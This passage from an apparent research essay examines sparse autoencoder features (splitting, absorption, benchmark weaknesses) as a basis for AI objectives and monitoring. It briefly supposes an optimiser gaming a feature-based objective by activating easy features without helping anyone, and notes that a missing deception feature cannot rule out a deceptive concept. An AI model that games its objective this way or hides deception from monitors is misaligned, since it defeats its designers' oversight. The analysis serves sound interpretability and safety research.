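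Bricken and colleagues called this *feature splitting*. They suggested that the model has some ideal set of very specific features, many of them closely related, and that a small dictionary summarises each group of related features. If so, dictionaries of different sizes are like maps at different scales, and choosing the right size matters less. But the splits did not form a simple hierarchy, since features from one dictionary could both split and merge in the next.

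*Absorption* is harder to explain as a change of scale. Lamsiyah and colleagues use the term for when a specialised feature replaces a broader one in some of the cases the broader one should cover. For example, a dictionary might contain a feature for helping people and another for nursing the sick. If the nursing feature also carries the information that somebody is helping, the autoencoder can reduce its penalty by leaving the general feature off. A designer who monitored the general feature would then fail to count nursing as helping people. CLIP's unit for the United States has a similar gap for American cities.

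Experiments with synthetic data show that the method can be sensitive to its settings even when there is a correct answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues that used data generated from 128 known features. It tested a type of autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of features active for each input. The autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the true features when that number was 20, but only 23.4% when it was 50. With a real language model, researchers have no list of true features against which to check their choice.

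The survey also covers methods that represent some concepts as planes or curved surfaces instead of single directions. If a network represents a target concept in one of these ways, no dictionary of single directions will contain it as one entry, however large the dictionary is.

### Weak results against simpler methods

A dictionary can be useful without being unique, so we can also judge it by how well it performs on practical tasks. One benchmark in the survey tests whether researchers can make a language model answer in a chosen language by changing its activations. The simple method, subtracting average activations, is the one Chen, Arditi and colleagues used to find persona vectors. It scored 84.5 on a scale that combines the right language with a relevant answer. The same subtraction with sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods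 used different layers, so the autoencoder may not be responsible for the whole gap.

Some researchers found that autoencoder features worked better for classification than a model's original activations. In another study, much of the apparent advantage disappeared when the simpler probes could also combine information from the whole text.

These comparisons favour simple methods because the researchers already know what they are looking for and have examples of it. An autoencoder can find features nobody has thought of, such as the one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Designers with labelled examples of a target concept might therefore do better to find it with an ordinary probe, then use a sparse autoencoder to look for similar concepts that the probe could have found by mistake. If the target is kindness, for instance, they might find a feature for flattery and add examples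 that distinguish the two.

### Pointing without a definitive list

Whether a network has one correct list of features depends partly on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit to, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. The definition also assumes that large networks dedicate units to the same properties, which is the kind of convergence the natural abstraction hypothesis is meant to establish. If they don't, the definition doesn't pick out a correct list.

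The first step doesn't need such a list. If a direction detects Arabic script in new text, and strengthening it makes the model write Arabic, then the model represents Arabic script, even if a larger dictionary splits the feature into five. But researchers can no longer call the concept one of the network's basic parts. Nor can they meaningfully count the network's concepts, since a count of interpretable features may mostly reflect the size of the dictionary.

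The fifth step, making an objective depend on the concept, faces a bigger problem because an objective has to use one particular quantity. Suppose a small dictionary has a single feature for helping, and a larger one has separate features for helping strangers, relatives and customers. The designers could use the single feature, but absorption may stop it from activating in some cases of helping. If they add up the three specific features, a plan that activates each of them at 0.6 scores 1.8, while a plan that helps a stranger as well as possible might score only 1. If they take the highest of the three, an optimiser can score well by activating whichever feature is easiest to activate without helping anyone.

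These formulas may agree about most ordinary cases, but an optimiser would pursue different plans under each. To choose between them, designers have to decide what kinds of help should count and how to weigh them. Training the autoencoder doesn't settle this, because it rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active features. Designers therefore still have to do some of the work of specifying values, as they do when they compose a target from several concepts.

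Because the autoencoder reconstructs the activations incompletely, an objective based on its features misses any part of the target concept that those features leave out. Researchers who edit a feature can avoid this loss by adding only the change to the original activations, but the objective has no such remedy. The incomplete reconstruction also means that designers who find no feature for deception can't conclude that the model has no concept of deception, which undermines the hope of enumerative safety.

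Designers could train several dictionaries of different sizes and reject any plan whose score varies widely between them. This would catch some gaps and accidental splits without anyone having to decide which dictionary was correct. But it would miss any confusion in the activations themselves. In the pentagon network, for example, every dictionary would give a cat beside a tree the same score as a faint car.
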